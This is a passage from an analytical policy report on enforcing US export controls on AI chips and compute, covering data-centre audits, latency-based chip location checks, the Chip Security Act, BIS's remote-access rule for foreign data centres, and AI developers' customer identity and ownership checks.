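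Private auditors could make up for the shortage of officials. BIS has no system for accrediting them, though Avellar's report suggests that one could help. Besides setting standards for the audits, accreditation would also need to cover how auditors are hired, because a company that chooses and pays its own auditor may not rehire a strict one. BIS could instead assign auditors to sites and have exporters pay into a common fund. It could also send a second auditor to a few sites at random and withdraw accreditation from anyone whose report doesn't match the second auditor's.

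Remote video costs less than a visit, but the Super Micro auditor allegedly received remote video that had been faked without AI. Live video that the auditor directs is harder to stage than a recording. The auditor can choose a rack, ask someone to disconnect a particular server, and check whether that server disappears from the network at the same moment. This is still weaker evidence than a visit, because the auditor can't tell from the video which building the camera is in.

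### How signal delay limits distance

Nothing travels faster than light, so the time a chip takes to answer a message sets an upper limit on its distance. The check needs a trusted reference server at a known place, which engineers call a landmark, and a chip with its own secret key:

1. The landmark sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its key and sends it back.
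3. The landmark verifies the signature, which proves which chip answered, and stops the clock.

Because the number is random, nobody can prepare the answer in advance. The signal has to go there and back, so

greatest distance = speed × reply time ÷ 2.

Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 2 milliseconds or less places the chip within about 200 kilometres of the landmark. A cautious checker would use the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 kilometres per millisecond, because radio links are faster than fibre.

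| Reply time | Greatest distance by fibre | Greatest distance at the speed of light in a vacuum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 100 km | 150 km |
| 2 ms | 200 km | 300 km |
| 10 ms | 1,000 km | 1,500 km |
| 13 ms | 1,300 km | 1,950 km |

Delays can only make a chip seem further away than it is, so a fast reply is strong evidence that the chip has not gone far. Cables rarely run in a straight line, and signing takes time. If these add 3 milliseconds for a chip 50 kilometres away, the reply takes 3.5 milliseconds and shows only that the chip is within 350 kilometres of the landmark. A slow reply is therefore weak evidence that a chip has moved.

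The time limit for a reply depends on the distance to the nearest place where the chip must not be. From Singapore, the closest large part of China is the island of Hainan, almost 2,000 kilometres away. A reply within 13 milliseconds rules out Hainan, even if the signal travelled at the speed of light. A data centre in Singapore should be able to meet that limit comfortably on an ordinary connection. Taiwan is much harder because the Chinese coast is less than 200 kilometres from Taipei. A reply within 2 milliseconds to a landmark in Taipei would be consistent with a chip on either side of the strait. The checker would need a stricter limit or a landmark further east, and slow connections would then cause more failures among honest data centres.

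The method also depends on the chip being switched on and connected. Avellar notes that it offers limited visibility during shipping and warehousing, and Company-1 claimed to be keeping its servers in storage. A rule would have to set how long a chip may go without a location check. A 60-day limit would have raised an alarm about the servers in the $510 million wave in July 2025, several weeks before the audit. It would also flag a genuine buyer whose building was late, so an alarm should lead to a visit, not an automatic penalty.

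Combining the methods saves staff. If automatic checks cleared 900 of the 1,000 sites in the example above, five or six officers could visit the other 100 in a year. BIS would also want to visit some of the cleared sites at random, in case someone had copied a chip's key and was using a computer near the landmark to answer in the chip's place.

Location checks do not identify remote users. If 1,000 GPUs in a Singapore data centre all reply within 2 milliseconds, the results are the same whether the tenant is a local hospital or a company in Shenzhen. An on-site inspector can examine the lease, the staff and the operator's records, but relies on those records for the tenants' names. Only the operator's own checks can establish who the tenants are.

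### NVIDIA's location software

In December 2025 NVIDIA announced software that lets data centres monitor their GPUs, and stressed that it was optional. Customers install a small program on their servers that reports temperature, power use and faults to an NVIDIA service. The tool, now called Fleet Intelligence, can also estimate a GPU's location from the time signals take to travel between it and NVIDIA's servers. PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs*, citing Reuters, compares its accuracy to that of locating a computer by its internet address. An internet address usually identifies the right country but is much less reliable for a city or a building.

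The software can also perform attestation, in which a GPU measures its own firmware and signs the result with a key stored on the chip. NVIDIA's service then compares the measurements with the expected values. This would expose a non-working replica, which has no key to sign with. NVIDIA supports attestation in Fleet Intelligence only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. Of the three models in the Super Micro indictment, that includes only the B200, a Blackwell chip. The H100 and H200 belong to the older Hopper generation.

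Under a policy change on 30 November 2026, NVIDIA will require neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tool, Martin reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). NVIDIA will also continue its own visits to customer sites. According to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, the tool will help NVIDIA verify the identity and location of hardware during BIS inspections.

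NVIDIA has not disclosed how it will enforce the new requirement or what happens to a neocloud that refuses. The tool monitors just over 100,000 GPUs, less than 2 per cent of one year's sales. A company that intends to resell its servers is unlikely to install the tool on all of them, so NVIDIA would have to compare the GPUs that report with the serial numbers it sold and ask about the rest. The requirement also covers only neoclouds, while Company-1 and Flying Tiger, the trading firm in the Taiwan indictment, presented themselves as buying servers for their own use.

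Some sellers welcome Fleet Intelligence as a way to get their customers approved. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an American server company with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that the new export rules were adding work for honest customers who had already passed screening. He said that if promising to install the tool helped them get approval, "by all means, we're going to do it". BIS could count a verified location in favour of a licence application.

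### The Chip Security Act

Congress is close to making some form of check after delivery compulsory. Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and support grew that November amid reports about Megaspeed, a Singapore customer of NVIDIA that is under US criminal investigation for alleged smuggling. Megaspeed says it complies with export law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to The Lobby News' bill tracker, *Chip Security Act*. The vote came a week after the Super Micro indictment became public.

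By early December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to put the bill into the annual defence package, and the last committee chairman whose approval it needed had signed off, as Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress still has to pass the package, which it has done every year for half a century.

The act would direct the Commerce Department to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips sent abroad, though the mechanism need not be part of the chip. A July 2025 draft from the House Rules Committee, *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), listed periodic audits at the approved site, periodic certifications by a US-headquartered company that keeps secure control of the chips, and location checks based on signal delay. It also let the Commerce Secretary choose other methods. The committee's March 2026 version still treats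 these as alternatives, so the law's effect would depend heavily on which the department picks. Audits by appointment allegedly failed in the Super Micro case. Certification makes more sense for a large American cloud company that runs its own data centres than for a trading firm.

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) similarly criticizes the March version for calling for "periodic" inspections, which need not be random or at short notice. Rehman, who disclaims legal expertise, is right about the risk, but the wording would still let the department order surprise visits. Rehman also objects to the deadlines. The department would have up to a year to impose the requirement, or until December 2027 if the bill becomes law this month. The requirement applies to chips when they are exported or transferred, so it would probably not reach servers that are already abroad and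 stay where they are.

The semiconductor industry's main objection has been feasibility. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says NVIDIA's representatives told him in technical discussions that the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). He has nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not comment. NVIDIA's decision to make its own tool compulsory for some customers is better evidence of feasibility than either statement, at least for identifying which country a chip is in. Infobae reports that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group in Washington, concluded in September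 that signal-based checks were the cheapest option.

### Privacy and security objections

Opponents also worry that a location feature could make chips less secure. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that the feature would give attackers a new weakness in the systems that the chips run. NVIDIA made a broader argument in August 2025, when some policymakers were suggesting ways to shut chips down remotely. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025) quotes the company as saying there is no such thing as a "good" secret backdoor.

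The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, replies that signal-based checks protect privacy and do not enable government surveillance. It adds that BIS could approve more exports if it could tell where the chips were. The privacy claim is strong for the signal itself, since the chip only has to sign a random number and does not need to send anything about its work. The claim is weaker for the results, because a database of every advanced chip's location would be valuable to foreign intelligence services and the owners' competitors. Whoever runs the landmarks would need to protect it, and the law could limit the risk by having them store only whether each chip passed.

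NVIDIA's objection to backdoors applies mainly to hidden features that can shut a chip down. A published protocol that can only answer location queries is much less useful to an attacker, although any new code may contain mistakes. NVIDIA has released its monitoring program as open source so that customers can inspect it, and says the program is read-only.

Foreign buyers may not accept that distinction. In July 2025 China's internet regulator questioned NVIDIA about whether H20 chips, a less powerful model sold in China, could reveal their location or be shut down remotely, according to Export Compliance Daily's *China Asks Nvidia to Explain Possible 'Security Risks' of Exported H20 Chips* (2025). Buyers in friendly countries might have similar worries about a feature that the US government requires. If they turned to other suppliers, the United States would lose sales and know less about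 where the world's AI computing power is.

The act as drafted would let officials find diverted chips but not switch them off. Foster plans a bill next year that would make every advanced chip verify a licence before it could operate. This would make diverted chips much less useful to their new owners, but it would also require the kind of shutdown function that NVIDIA and the Chinese regulator have objected to.

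## Duties on cloud providers to check tenants and refuse compute

Rented chips stay in the provider's building, so the provider can cut off a customer without any shutdown feature in the hardware. It can also ask again who owns the customer before each contract renewal.

Rental income gives a cloud provider a reason not to check its tenants. At an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, a tenant that rents 758 NVIDIA H100 chips for a year pays about $13 million. A provider that turns the tenant away loses that income, and the tenant can go to a competitor that asks fewer questions.

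### How cloud services came under export rules

BIS advised in January 2009 that providing computing capacity was outside the EAR, and it repeated the advice in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein. BIS took a similar view of software that foreign customers could use on an American server but not download.

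In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed requiring cloud providers to identify customers who use more than a set amount of computing power, keep records on them and report high-risk ones to the US government. Officials and industry would adjust the threshold over time so that it covered only the most advanced AI development. Egan and Heim argued that controls on cloud access are more precise than controls on chip sales, because a provider can limit how much computing power a customer uses and suspend access at any time.

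In January 2024 BIS proposed a similar rule for American cloud providers. It would have required them to verify the identity of foreign customers, make their foreign resellers do the same, and report foreign customers that were training large AI models that could be used in cyberattacks. The rule was still a proposal a year later, when President Trump revoked the executive order behind its AI reporting duty.

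BIS took a smaller step in May 2025 with a policy statement on suppliers to cloud providers that train AI models for companies from arms-embargoed countries. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, the statement treated such supply as a red flag for weapons or military-intelligence use, but it did not require a licence just for renting out compute.

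Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the Remote Access Security Act in 2025. He argued that China could use the cloud to sidestep existing controls on physical exports, according to Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*. The act would let BIS regulate foreign persons' remote access to items under the EAR, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. The House has passed the act, but it will lapse unless it becomes law before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

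BIS issued the remote access rule without waiting for the act. The rule followed a controversy over Megaspeed, the Singapore company under criminal investigation that supplies Chinese companies with computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia. According to a government timeline cited in NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026), the Commerce Department opened its inquiry in 2024 and asked NVIDIA for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. NVIDIA had stopped selling to the company by June 2025. Jensen Huang resigned as NVIDIA's chief executive the week before the rule, after scrutiny of his ties to a former Megaspeed executive.

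BIS (2026) issued a rule that, according to its press release, was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale sees this wording as a sign that government departments disagreed about whether to issue the rule. In the days before the rule was issued, the Treasury Secretary had said that the Commerce Department was late in restricting chip exports to Megaspeed.

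### The 12 million threshold

The core of the rule, section 744.24 of the EAR, requires a supplier to get a licence before sending advanced chips, or servers containing them, to a data centre in any foreign country if the supplier has "knowledge", in the EAR's broad sense, that the data centre gives or will give restricted-country companies access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP. The rule allows no licence exceptions, and BIS reviews applications case by case.

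BIS did not translate the threshold into hardware. The table gives estimates from National Law Review.

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 or H200 GPU | 15,832 | 758, or 95 eight-GPU servers |
| AMD MI325X GPU | 20,919 | 574 |
| NVIDIA B200 GPU | 36,000 | 334 |
| NVIDIA B300 GPU | 54,000 | 223 |
| NVIDIA rack of 72 B300 GPUs | 3,888,000 | 4 |

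It takes 758 H100s, with a total of 12,000,656 TPP, to cross the threshold. The threshold is lower than those in earlier US policy. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer buy 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence. BIS's advice of May 2025 singled out data centres of 10 megawatts or more, but 28 eight-GPU B300 servers exceed the new threshold and draw only about 0.4 megawatts.

BIS says it chose a level of computing power that can train or run advanced AI models. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second at its peak. At 40 per cent of that speed, 757 of them would perform just under 10²⁵ operations in a year. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. A customer that stays below BIS's threshold can therefore train a substantial model if it can wait.

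The threshold depends on how many chips a customer can use, not on how long it uses them. A Chinese company that rents 700 H100s for a year gets about 46 times as much computing as one that rents 800 for a week, but only the second exceeds the threshold of 12 million.

### Adding up tenants and sites

The rule is unclear about whether an operator must add together the computing power of several tenants. If three unrelated Chinese companies each rent 300 H100s from the same data centre, each has access to about 4.7 million TPP, and together they have 14.2 million. BIS refers to computing power for "companies" in its summary of the rule but for "an entity" in the background section. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) concludes that the rule is unclear on this point.

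Other law firms' advice is consistent with either reading. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) recommends tracking the computing power of each "customer group", while Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that operators will need to measure it across their whole customer base. Morrison Foerster suggests raising the method of aggregation with BIS, which is taking comments until 19 January 2027. Until BIS answers, operators would be safer adding up the computing power of all their restricted-country tenants.

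Whether tenants count towards the threshold separately or together greatly affects how much checking an operator must do. A data centre with 2,000 H100s has room for only two tenants above the threshold, so if tenants count separately, the operator can concentrate on its largest customers. If they count together, 95 Chinese start-ups renting one eight-GPU server each would exceed it, so the operator would have to establish who owns every small customer.

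An operator also has to add up computing power across linked data centres, which are sites whose networks let them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unit. A digital connection is enough to link them. If a tenant has 400 H100s in each of two cities and the provider manages them as one pool, the total is about 12.7 million. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing power they offer to restricted-country customers from the rest.

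The rule does not add up what a customer rents from unconnected providers, so a company could rent more than 12 million TPP in total without any provider needing a licence. Each provider would see only its own share. A regulator could see the total if it received regular reports from all of them, as it would under a scheme like Egan and Heim's.

### The customer's customers and owners

A tenant from an unrestricted country can also bring a data centre under the rule. According to the explanatory text that Holland & Knight quotes, this happens if the tenant is training AI models for a company from an arms-embargoed country, participating in that training or providing models to such a company. If a French developer rented 800 H100s in Norway to train a model for a bank in Shanghai, the data centre would need to know about the bank, despite having no contract with it.

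"Providing" models could cover far more customers than "training" them, because a developer might train a general model for worldwide sale and acquire its first Chinese customer a year later. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects data centres to change their contracts with tenants, and tenants to change theirs with their own customers, to get the information they need. In the same rule, BIS removed the AI Diffusion Rule's direct control on exporting model weights, yet a data centre may need a licence because its tenant hands over a finished model.

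The required checks also cover ownership more broadly than the licence requirement does. Whether a licence is needed depends on where a company or its ultimate parent is headquartered, but the supplier has to find out whether the data centre's own checks cover direct or indirect "ownership or control" by persons in Macau or a D:5 country. Holland & Knight thinks BIS may be reading "ultimate parent" broadly enough to include control without majority ownership.

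A Singapore company might have a Chinese fund as its largest shareholder, with a 30 per cent stake and a veto over the choice of chief executive. The company has no parent in the ordinary sense, and 30 per cent is well below the threshold in BIS's suspended Affiliates Rule. An operator that checked only for majority owners would miss the fund. An operator that found it would still have to decide whether the company counts as restricted, and the rule it is applying gives no percentage or list of rights for doing so. BIS could fix this by publishing examples.

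### When missing information counts as knowledge

Under section 744.24, BIS expects a seller to obtain information about a foreign data centre's KYC checks even if there are no red flags. If the data centre declines or is "unable to provide" enough information to verify compliance, that is a red flag. BIS presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use unless the seller resolves the red flag before going ahead.

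This presumption works as a duty to withhold. Suppose a Japanese data centre orders 100 servers and its largest tenant won't disclose its owners, so the data centre can't answer the seller's questions. The seller can look for the information elsewhere, apply for a licence or hold back the servers, but it can't ship them just because nobody has shown that the tenant is Chinese. The data centre has a reason to press the tenant, because the tenant's silence is delaying the order.

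Before the rule, a data centre with a large Chinese tenant could say nothing and let the seller assume there was no problem. Now silence doesn't help it, so it has to disclose the tenant or make a false statement that prosecutors could use against it. Some operators may still lie, so the presumption works best on those that would stay silent but not commit fraud.

It will also delay some honest data centres, because privacy law or a confidentiality clause may stop an operator from naming its customers, and some operators will not want to give a customer list to a supplier that also deals with their competitors. An independent auditor could check the list and tell the seller only whether restricted-country tenants exceed the threshold. But the rule does not specify what information is "sufficient", so a seller would be taking a risk by accepting such a report until BIS says this is allowed.

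The duty also has little effect on a data centre that doesn't need more chips, because no seller is waiting for its answers. In that case, the rule relies on a separate duty that applies to whoever holds the hardware.

### Changes after delivery

BIS treats a change from a permitted use to a prohibited one as a transfer within a foreign country, even if the servers stay in the same racks under the same operator. If a data centre operator rents 700 H100s to a single Chinese company, which is below the threshold, it needs a licence before renting the company 60 more. WilmerHale notes that the rule makes no exception for foreign data centres run by American companies.

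A tenant's status can also change without the operator doing anything. If a Chinese group buys a Singapore start-up that rents 1,000 H100s, the operator now has a tenant with a Chinese parent, and may not find out unless the contract requires tenants to report changes of ownership. Katten recommends clauses that ban resale and restricted use, along with rights to audit, suspend and terminate. These clauses give the operator the contractual power to act quickly on the results of a late check.

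A supplier that ships chips without a licence now has to warn the recipient in writing. Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) places this duty in section 744.24(e). According to Jones Day, the notice must say that supplying restricted-country companies above the threshold requires a licence, and that whoever uses or transfers the chips for that purpose must obtain it. The recipient also has to follow BIS's KYC guidance. This makes it hard for a data centre to claim later that it thought its obligations ended at delivery. Suppliers do not have to send notices for chips they shipped before 19 November 2026, but the control on changes of use applies to those chips too.

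Data centres that already supplied restricted-country companies on a significant scale have 90 days to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, operators must hold the licence by 17 February 2027, and a pending application is not enough. BIS has not promised to decide applications in time, and it has already had to extend a deadline for chip designers seeking approval.

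The legal consequence of missing the deadline is uncertain. An operator that keeps serving the same tenants on the same servers has not changed how the servers are used, so it may not have made a new transfer. WilmerHale points out that the rule doesn't specify which prohibition the licence would lift. The threat of future restrictions still works, because an operator that lost access to new American chips would soon struggle to compete.

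### The exemption for recommender systems

Computing power used exclusively for a commercial recommender system needs no licence under section 744.24. The system must rank, filter or suggest products, services or content based on users' behaviour, their past transactions or the features of the items. BIS says these functions do not pose the same threat to national security. The supplier must report the customer, the aggregate TPP and the checks it made. The exemption does not cover systems that generate new text, images, audio, video or software.

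The line between exempt recommender systems and other AI may be hard to maintain in practice. An online shop's system qualifies if it only chooses which shoes to show a customer, but not if it also writes the descriptions. WilmerHale reads the exemption as applying when the data centre supplies computing power only for a recommender system. On a strict reading, a Chinese retailer that rents 1,000 H100s for recommendations and 50 for a chatbot could lose the exemption for all of them. A more generous reading would exempt the 1,000 and count only the 50.

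An operator generally can't see which of these tasks a tenant is running, so it has to rely on what the tenant tells it. It could ask for a technical description and reserve the right to inspect. It could also give the recommender system its own group of servers, so that running other work there would more clearly breach the contract.

Katten also found a contradiction in the rule. Its explanatory text says existing operators serving recommender systems may continue for 90 days and then need a licence, which would leave them worse off than the exemption suggests. An operator relying on the exemption should ask BIS about this before February.

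### The older control and past deals

Since November 2023, exporting advanced chips "for an entity" headquartered in a restricted country has required a licence. *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) explains that this control predates the AI Diffusion Rule and remained in force after the rule was suspended in May 2025.

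In November 2026 BIS said that "for an entity" had always covered more than deliveries to the restricted company. In its view, the control also applies if the company is the direct or indirect purchaser, or the "exclusive or primary" remote user of a data centre, meaning it uses more than 50 per cent of the total computing power. The 50 per cent test can therefore cover small data centres below the new threshold. In the table below, one Chinese company rents H100s in an unrestricted country.

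| Data centre's H100s | Rented by the Chinese company | Over 50 per cent? | Over 12 million TPP? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | Yes | No |
| 2,000 | 1,200 | Yes | Yes |
| 10,000 | 3,000 | No | Yes |
| 10,000 | 700 | No | No |

The first and last rows show how differently size counts under the two tests. On BIS's reading, a supplier needed a licence for the small data centre with 60 rented chips, but needs none under either test for the large one with 700.

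NVIDIA told data centre operators in early November 2026 that 51 per cent of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole*. That instruction resembles the 50 per cent test. An operator with 10,000 H100s could follow it and still be far above the new threshold, since the 49 per cent it could provide to Chinese companies is about 78 million TPP.

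BIS advises companies that have violated the older control to disclose the violation voluntarily. Many operators and suppliers thought they were acting lawfully. National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster*, written after BIS abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule in 2025, concluded that no US export control would restrict renting out compute once the rule was formally rescinded. National Law Review now objects that BIS is applying its interpretation retroactively, and Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about past deals "contestable".

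BIS has an argument from the wording, because a chip can be "for" a company that never receives it, just as a car can be for an employee whose firm owns it. The regulation doesn't say "to an entity", and a data centre built entirely for one Chinese tenant fits its wording fairly naturally.

BIS's own conduct mostly suggests otherwise. The regulation's example is a Chinese-headquartered cloud provider operating in another country, which would receive the chips rather than rent them. The 50 per cent figure does not appear in the 2023 wording that defines the covered entities. BIS's policy statement of May 2025 treated training for Chinese companies as a warning sign, which would have been a strangely mild response if many of those deals already required a licence. As recently as 31 May 2026, BIS (2026) said that bona fide data centre operators acting consistently with the EAR did not have to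 stop their ongoing activities.

BIS's case is therefore reasonable for a cluster that a Chinese company commissioned and uses alone. It is much weaker for a data centre where a Chinese tenant happened to pass 50 per cent, because nobody could have worked out that figure from the text. Disclosure may reduce the penalty for such a data centre's operator, but it also concedes a point the operator might have won. Katten suggests taking legal advice before disclosing.

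### Whether BIS has the authority

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets BIS control exports based on who will use an item and for what. A seller that ships servers to a foreign data centre is exporting goods, so BIS has a strong claim to regulate that sale even if its concern is the data centre's tenant. Its claim is more doubtful when the servers are already in place and only the tenant changes, because BIS is then in substance regulating a service, and the provider and tenant may both be foreign companies.

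WilmerHale notes that BIS supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because BIS thought it needed the new power. Together with BIS's advice of 2009 and 2014, that support gives a challenger a good argument that BIS lacks the power under existing law. But an agency can ask for explicit authority without admitting that it has none, and Congress may have wanted to remove doubt.

The 2018 act also exempts BIS's work under it from the usual federal law on judicial review of agency rules, so a company may have to wait until BIS penalises it before it can challenge the rule. Few suppliers will want to take that risk. Doubts about BIS's authority may matter more in negotiations over penalties than in court.

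### Data centres in the United States

Section 744.24 doesn't cover computing power rented from a data centre inside the United States. It controls exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country, and chips in a US data centre have not left the country, as National Law Review explains. The rule applies to an operator that rents 1,000 H100s in Malaysia to a Chinese company, but not to one that rents the company the same chips in Virginia.

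The difference is partly defensible, because American officials can demand records from a provider in Virginia and shut down an illegal service without a foreign government's help. But the chips can train the same model in the United States or abroad, and the rule gives American data centres no new duty to find out who their tenants are. The January 2024 proposal targeted these providers. The Remote Access Security Act could also close the gap, because it would cover foreign persons' remote access to items subject to the EAR, which include chips in the United States.

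### Can a seller check its customer's customers?

A seller knows about the tenants only from the operator's records, and a tenant may be the only source of any information in them about its own clients.

The size of the threshold makes part of the task easier. If each tenant counts separately, the seller doesn't need to identify them all, only to account for enough chips that no hidden tenant could exceed the threshold. Suppose a data centre has 2,000 H100s and the operator provides convincing evidence about the tenants using 1,300 of them. The other 700 can't put any single tenant over 12 million TPP, so the seller could reasonably stop there. If the rule adds tenants together, the 700 are still too few by themselves, but the seller must also count any chips used by restricted-country tenants among the first 1,300.

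This arithmetic works for computing power that tenants use themselves. It fails if a tenant resells its share or trains models for others, because the operator's records show only a legitimate company using a known number of chips. A seller can ask for the reseller's customer list and a signed statement about whom the models are for, but it can rarely verify either and has no contract that lets it audit the tenant.

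Government officials may know things the seller can't find out, such as a link between a start-up and a military institute. The rule lets BIS inform a company that specified items need a licence because of an unacceptable risk of prohibited use or diversion. The seller then has to hold back the goods, whatever its own checks found. This power depends on the quality of BIS's information, but it means the system doesn't rely entirely on private companies' checks of their customers.

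### The arguments for and against

The government's main argument is consistency. BIS calls the new control a "logical extension" of existing ones. Before the rule, a Chinese company needed a licence to own 1,000 H100s in Malaysia but appeared free to rent them and train the same model. Lawler made a similar argument for his bill.

Critics could fairly argue that supervised renting is a safer outlet for Chinese demand than ownership, because a provider can end the contract. They could also argue that closing this outlet will make smuggling more profitable. The rule partly addresses these concerns, since BIS reviews rental cases individually, whereas it generally presumes denial when a restricted-country company wants the chips themselves. But a provider can't recover a model that the tenant has already trained and copied, so BIS would have to examine the purpose of a rental before the rental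 began.

The costs fall mainly on foreign data centres and their suppliers. Katten expects most projects in places such as Europe to continue serving ordinary customers as before, and identifies large dedicated clusters, opaque resellers and Chinese-controlled affiliates as the likely problems. This group is fairly narrow, but every operator has to run checks to show that it falls outside it.

China's foreign ministry called the rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" and said China would take the measures necessary to protect its interests, Global News reports. Operators in Southeast Asia that built their business on Chinese tenants have the most immediate problem. They risk losing their supply of American chips unless they obtain a licence or reduce what those tenants use by 17 February 2027.

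## Identity and status checks for AI model access

AI developers also turn some customers away, mostly under their own terms of service rather than because export law requires it. A developer that keeps its model on servers it controls can close an account at any time, as a cloud provider can. But it may have millions of customers who each pay a few dollars a month, so it can't afford to trace who owns every one.

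### Who deals with the user

A customer can reach the same model by several routes, and a different company holds the account on each.

| Route | Who holds the user's account | What the developer usually sees |
|---|---|---|
| Direct subscription or API | The developer | The account, the payment and the requests |
| Cloud marketplace, where a cloud company offers other firms' models | The cloud company | Less, and sometimes neither the customer's name nor the requests |
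| Aggregator, which offers many developers' models through one account | The aggregator | The aggregator's account and its combined requests |
| An app built on the model | The app maker | The app maker's account and what its users write |

The developer sets the terms for all of these routes but can check only its direct customers itself, and it depends on intermediaries to check the rest. When Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, excluded Chinese-owned companies in 2025, the change also affected customers who reach Claude through other companies' clouds, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Bars Companies Majority-Owned by Chinese Entities from Buying its AI Services*. The cloud company has those customers' contracts and billing details, so it is better placed to look into their owners, though it also earns money from their use.

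App makers have to apply the model developer's access rules to their own users, whom the developer may never identify. For example, OpenAI does not support API use in Russia, and a contributor to its developer forum points out in *Organization Verification Policy* that customers may not offer services there either. A Berlin company with a translation app built on OpenAI's models would therefore have to block users in Russia.

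### What developers ask for

The most basic status to check is the customer's country. Anthropic's terms prohibit use in certain regions because of legal, regulatory and security risks, according to its *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025). OpenAI's products are also unavailable in China. A customer declares its country by accepting the terms, and the developer can check payment details and network addresses for contradictions.

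Anthropic added an ownership test in September 2025 because companies from restricted regions had kept using its services through subsidiaries elsewhere. Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) reports that the test excludes organisations, wherever they operate, that are more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies in unsupported regions.

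The suspended Affiliates Rule, by comparison, starts at exactly 50 per cent and applies only to owners on a US restricted list. A joint venture split equally between a Chinese company and a German one is below Anthropic's threshold. But Anthropic said it aimed to exclude companies under "control" from unsupported regions, so it could still refuse the joint venture. A private company can settle doubtful cases by declining the business, whereas BIS has to write a test that thousands of exporters can apply in the same way. A refused customer usually has less chance to contest a private company's decision than one made by BIS.

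OpenAI has gone furthest in asking for documents. Its *API Organization Verification* describes two procedures that, as of October 2026, OpenAI may require before a customer can use certain products, features or models. In business verification, a company gives its legal name, address and activities or intended use. OpenAI may compare these with official registration or tax records and screen the company for risk. In identity verification, a person photographs an original government ID and, if asked, takes a selfie. OpenAI rejects scans, screenshots and digital ID cards. Each person can verify only one account or organisation.

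Existing users may also face a check. OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* explains that the company occasionally asks users for information to make sure they are eligible, and that it makes no exceptions.

| Status | What the customer declares | Evidence | When it matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | It is in a supported region | Little at sign-up; payment and network data may contradict it later | Throughout use |
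| Ownership (Anthropic) | Companies from unsupported regions don't own more than half of it | Company records, where registers are open | At sign-up and after any change of owner |
| Business (OpenAI) | Name, address, activities or intended use | Official documents and registration or tax records | Before access to certain products |
| Person (OpenAI) | Name and date of birth | Physical ID and sometimes a selfie | Before access to certain products, or on request |

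No document in this table proves intended use. A registration certificate can show that a software company exists, but the company may plan to resell its access. OpenAI's identity check also doesn't always establish nationality, because it accepts driving licences and residence permits as well as passports. A Chinese citizen with a German residence permit could pass. Such a check is reasonable if the aim is to know who is responsible for an account, but it would not satisfy a rule based on citizenship.

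### Stronger models for vetted users

Developers can also offer different versions of a model to different groups. In June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of its most capable model line, Mythos. Fable 5 doesn't answer some questions about cybersecurity and biology. Ghaffary and Eastland's *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* reports that Claude passes those questions to an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic limited Mythos itself to selected partners, for securing critical software.

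The vetted group is small enough for thorough checks. Anthropic announced that it was expanding Project Glasswing, its programme for vetted partners, to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries. At an assumed $10,000 per investigation, vetting the new organisations would cost $1.5 million. Fable 5, by contrast, went to hundreds of millions of people, and Anthropic could give most of them nearly all of the model's capabilities without asking who they were.

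However, this arrangement leaves out people with good reasons to want the stronger version. A freelance security researcher does much the same work as a bank's security team but has no compliance department to complete an application. Vetting an organisation also doesn't show which of its employees is using the model.

Reserving abilities for vetted users also depends on the filters in the public version. Anyone who can get around them has those abilities without passing any check. Anthropic suspects that no developer can yet make a model fully resistant to such methods, known as jailbreaks, so it also monitors use to shut down the ones that succeed.

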